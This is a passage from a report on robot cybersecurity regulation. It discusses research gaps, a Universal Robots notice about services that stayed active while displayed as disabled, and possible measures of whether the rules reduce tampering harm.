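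Researchers have also studied accidents more than attacks. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. Committees writing the next rules will therefore have less research to draw on for tampering than for collisions.

### Whether the rules have any effect

A requirement doesn't show that manufacturers follow it, or that following it prevents attacks. For example, Universal Robots' parent company, Teradyne Robotics, holds a certificate under IEC 62443-4-1, the part of the series on developing products securely (Universal Robots, *Cyber Security Management Certificate*, 2026). Yet Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (March 2026) told customers that on robots with software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, some services kept running after the screen showed them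 as disabled. A customer who had followed the manual and switched off every unused service would have thought the robot was more secure than it was.

The company found the error in its own testing and told its customers, which is how a sound development process should work. The certificate is therefore some evidence of good practice. But it covers the development process, and an auditor who approves a process hasn't examined every product made under it.

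Injury figures can't show whether the new rules reduce harm from tampering, because accident records contain no confirmed tampering injuries. The time companies take to fix flaws would be a more practical measure. If the share of confirmed fixes in the database of robot vulnerabilities rose from about half to 59% in a later set of the same size, chance would be an unlikely explanation, although companies might just have begun to announce fixes they used to make quietly. The reports that manufacturers must now file under the Cyber Resilience Act could add a second measure, but their number will probably rise at first as companies learn to comply, even if robots are becoming more secure.
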